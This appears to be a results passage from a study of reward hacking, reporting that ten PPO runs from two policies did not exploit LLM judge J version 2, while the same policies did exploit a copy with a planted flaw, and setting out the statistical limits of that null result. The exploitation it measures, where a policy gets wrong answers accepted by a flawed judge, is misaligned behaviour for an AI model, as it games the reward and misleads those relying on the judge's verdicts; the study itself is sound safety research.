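None of ten PPO runs exploited judge J, version 2, when the reward was J's probability of "yes". Five runs started from policy A (1.5 billion parameters) and five from policy B (1 billion). Each run had 300 steps of 256 answers and no KL penalty, and the policies ended 40 to 60 nats from their starting points. An answer key served as the gold standard on 200 new problems every ten steps. The share of answers that were wrong but accepted never rose by five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. With the same settings, both policies exploited a copy of J with a planted flaw that initially earned a reward about twice per step. The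 ten runs are compatible with an exploitation rate of up to 26% for this set-up, or more if runs from the same starting policy tend to have the same outcome. They do not rule out flaws that these policies rarely expose, or exploitation by longer runs or stronger policies.
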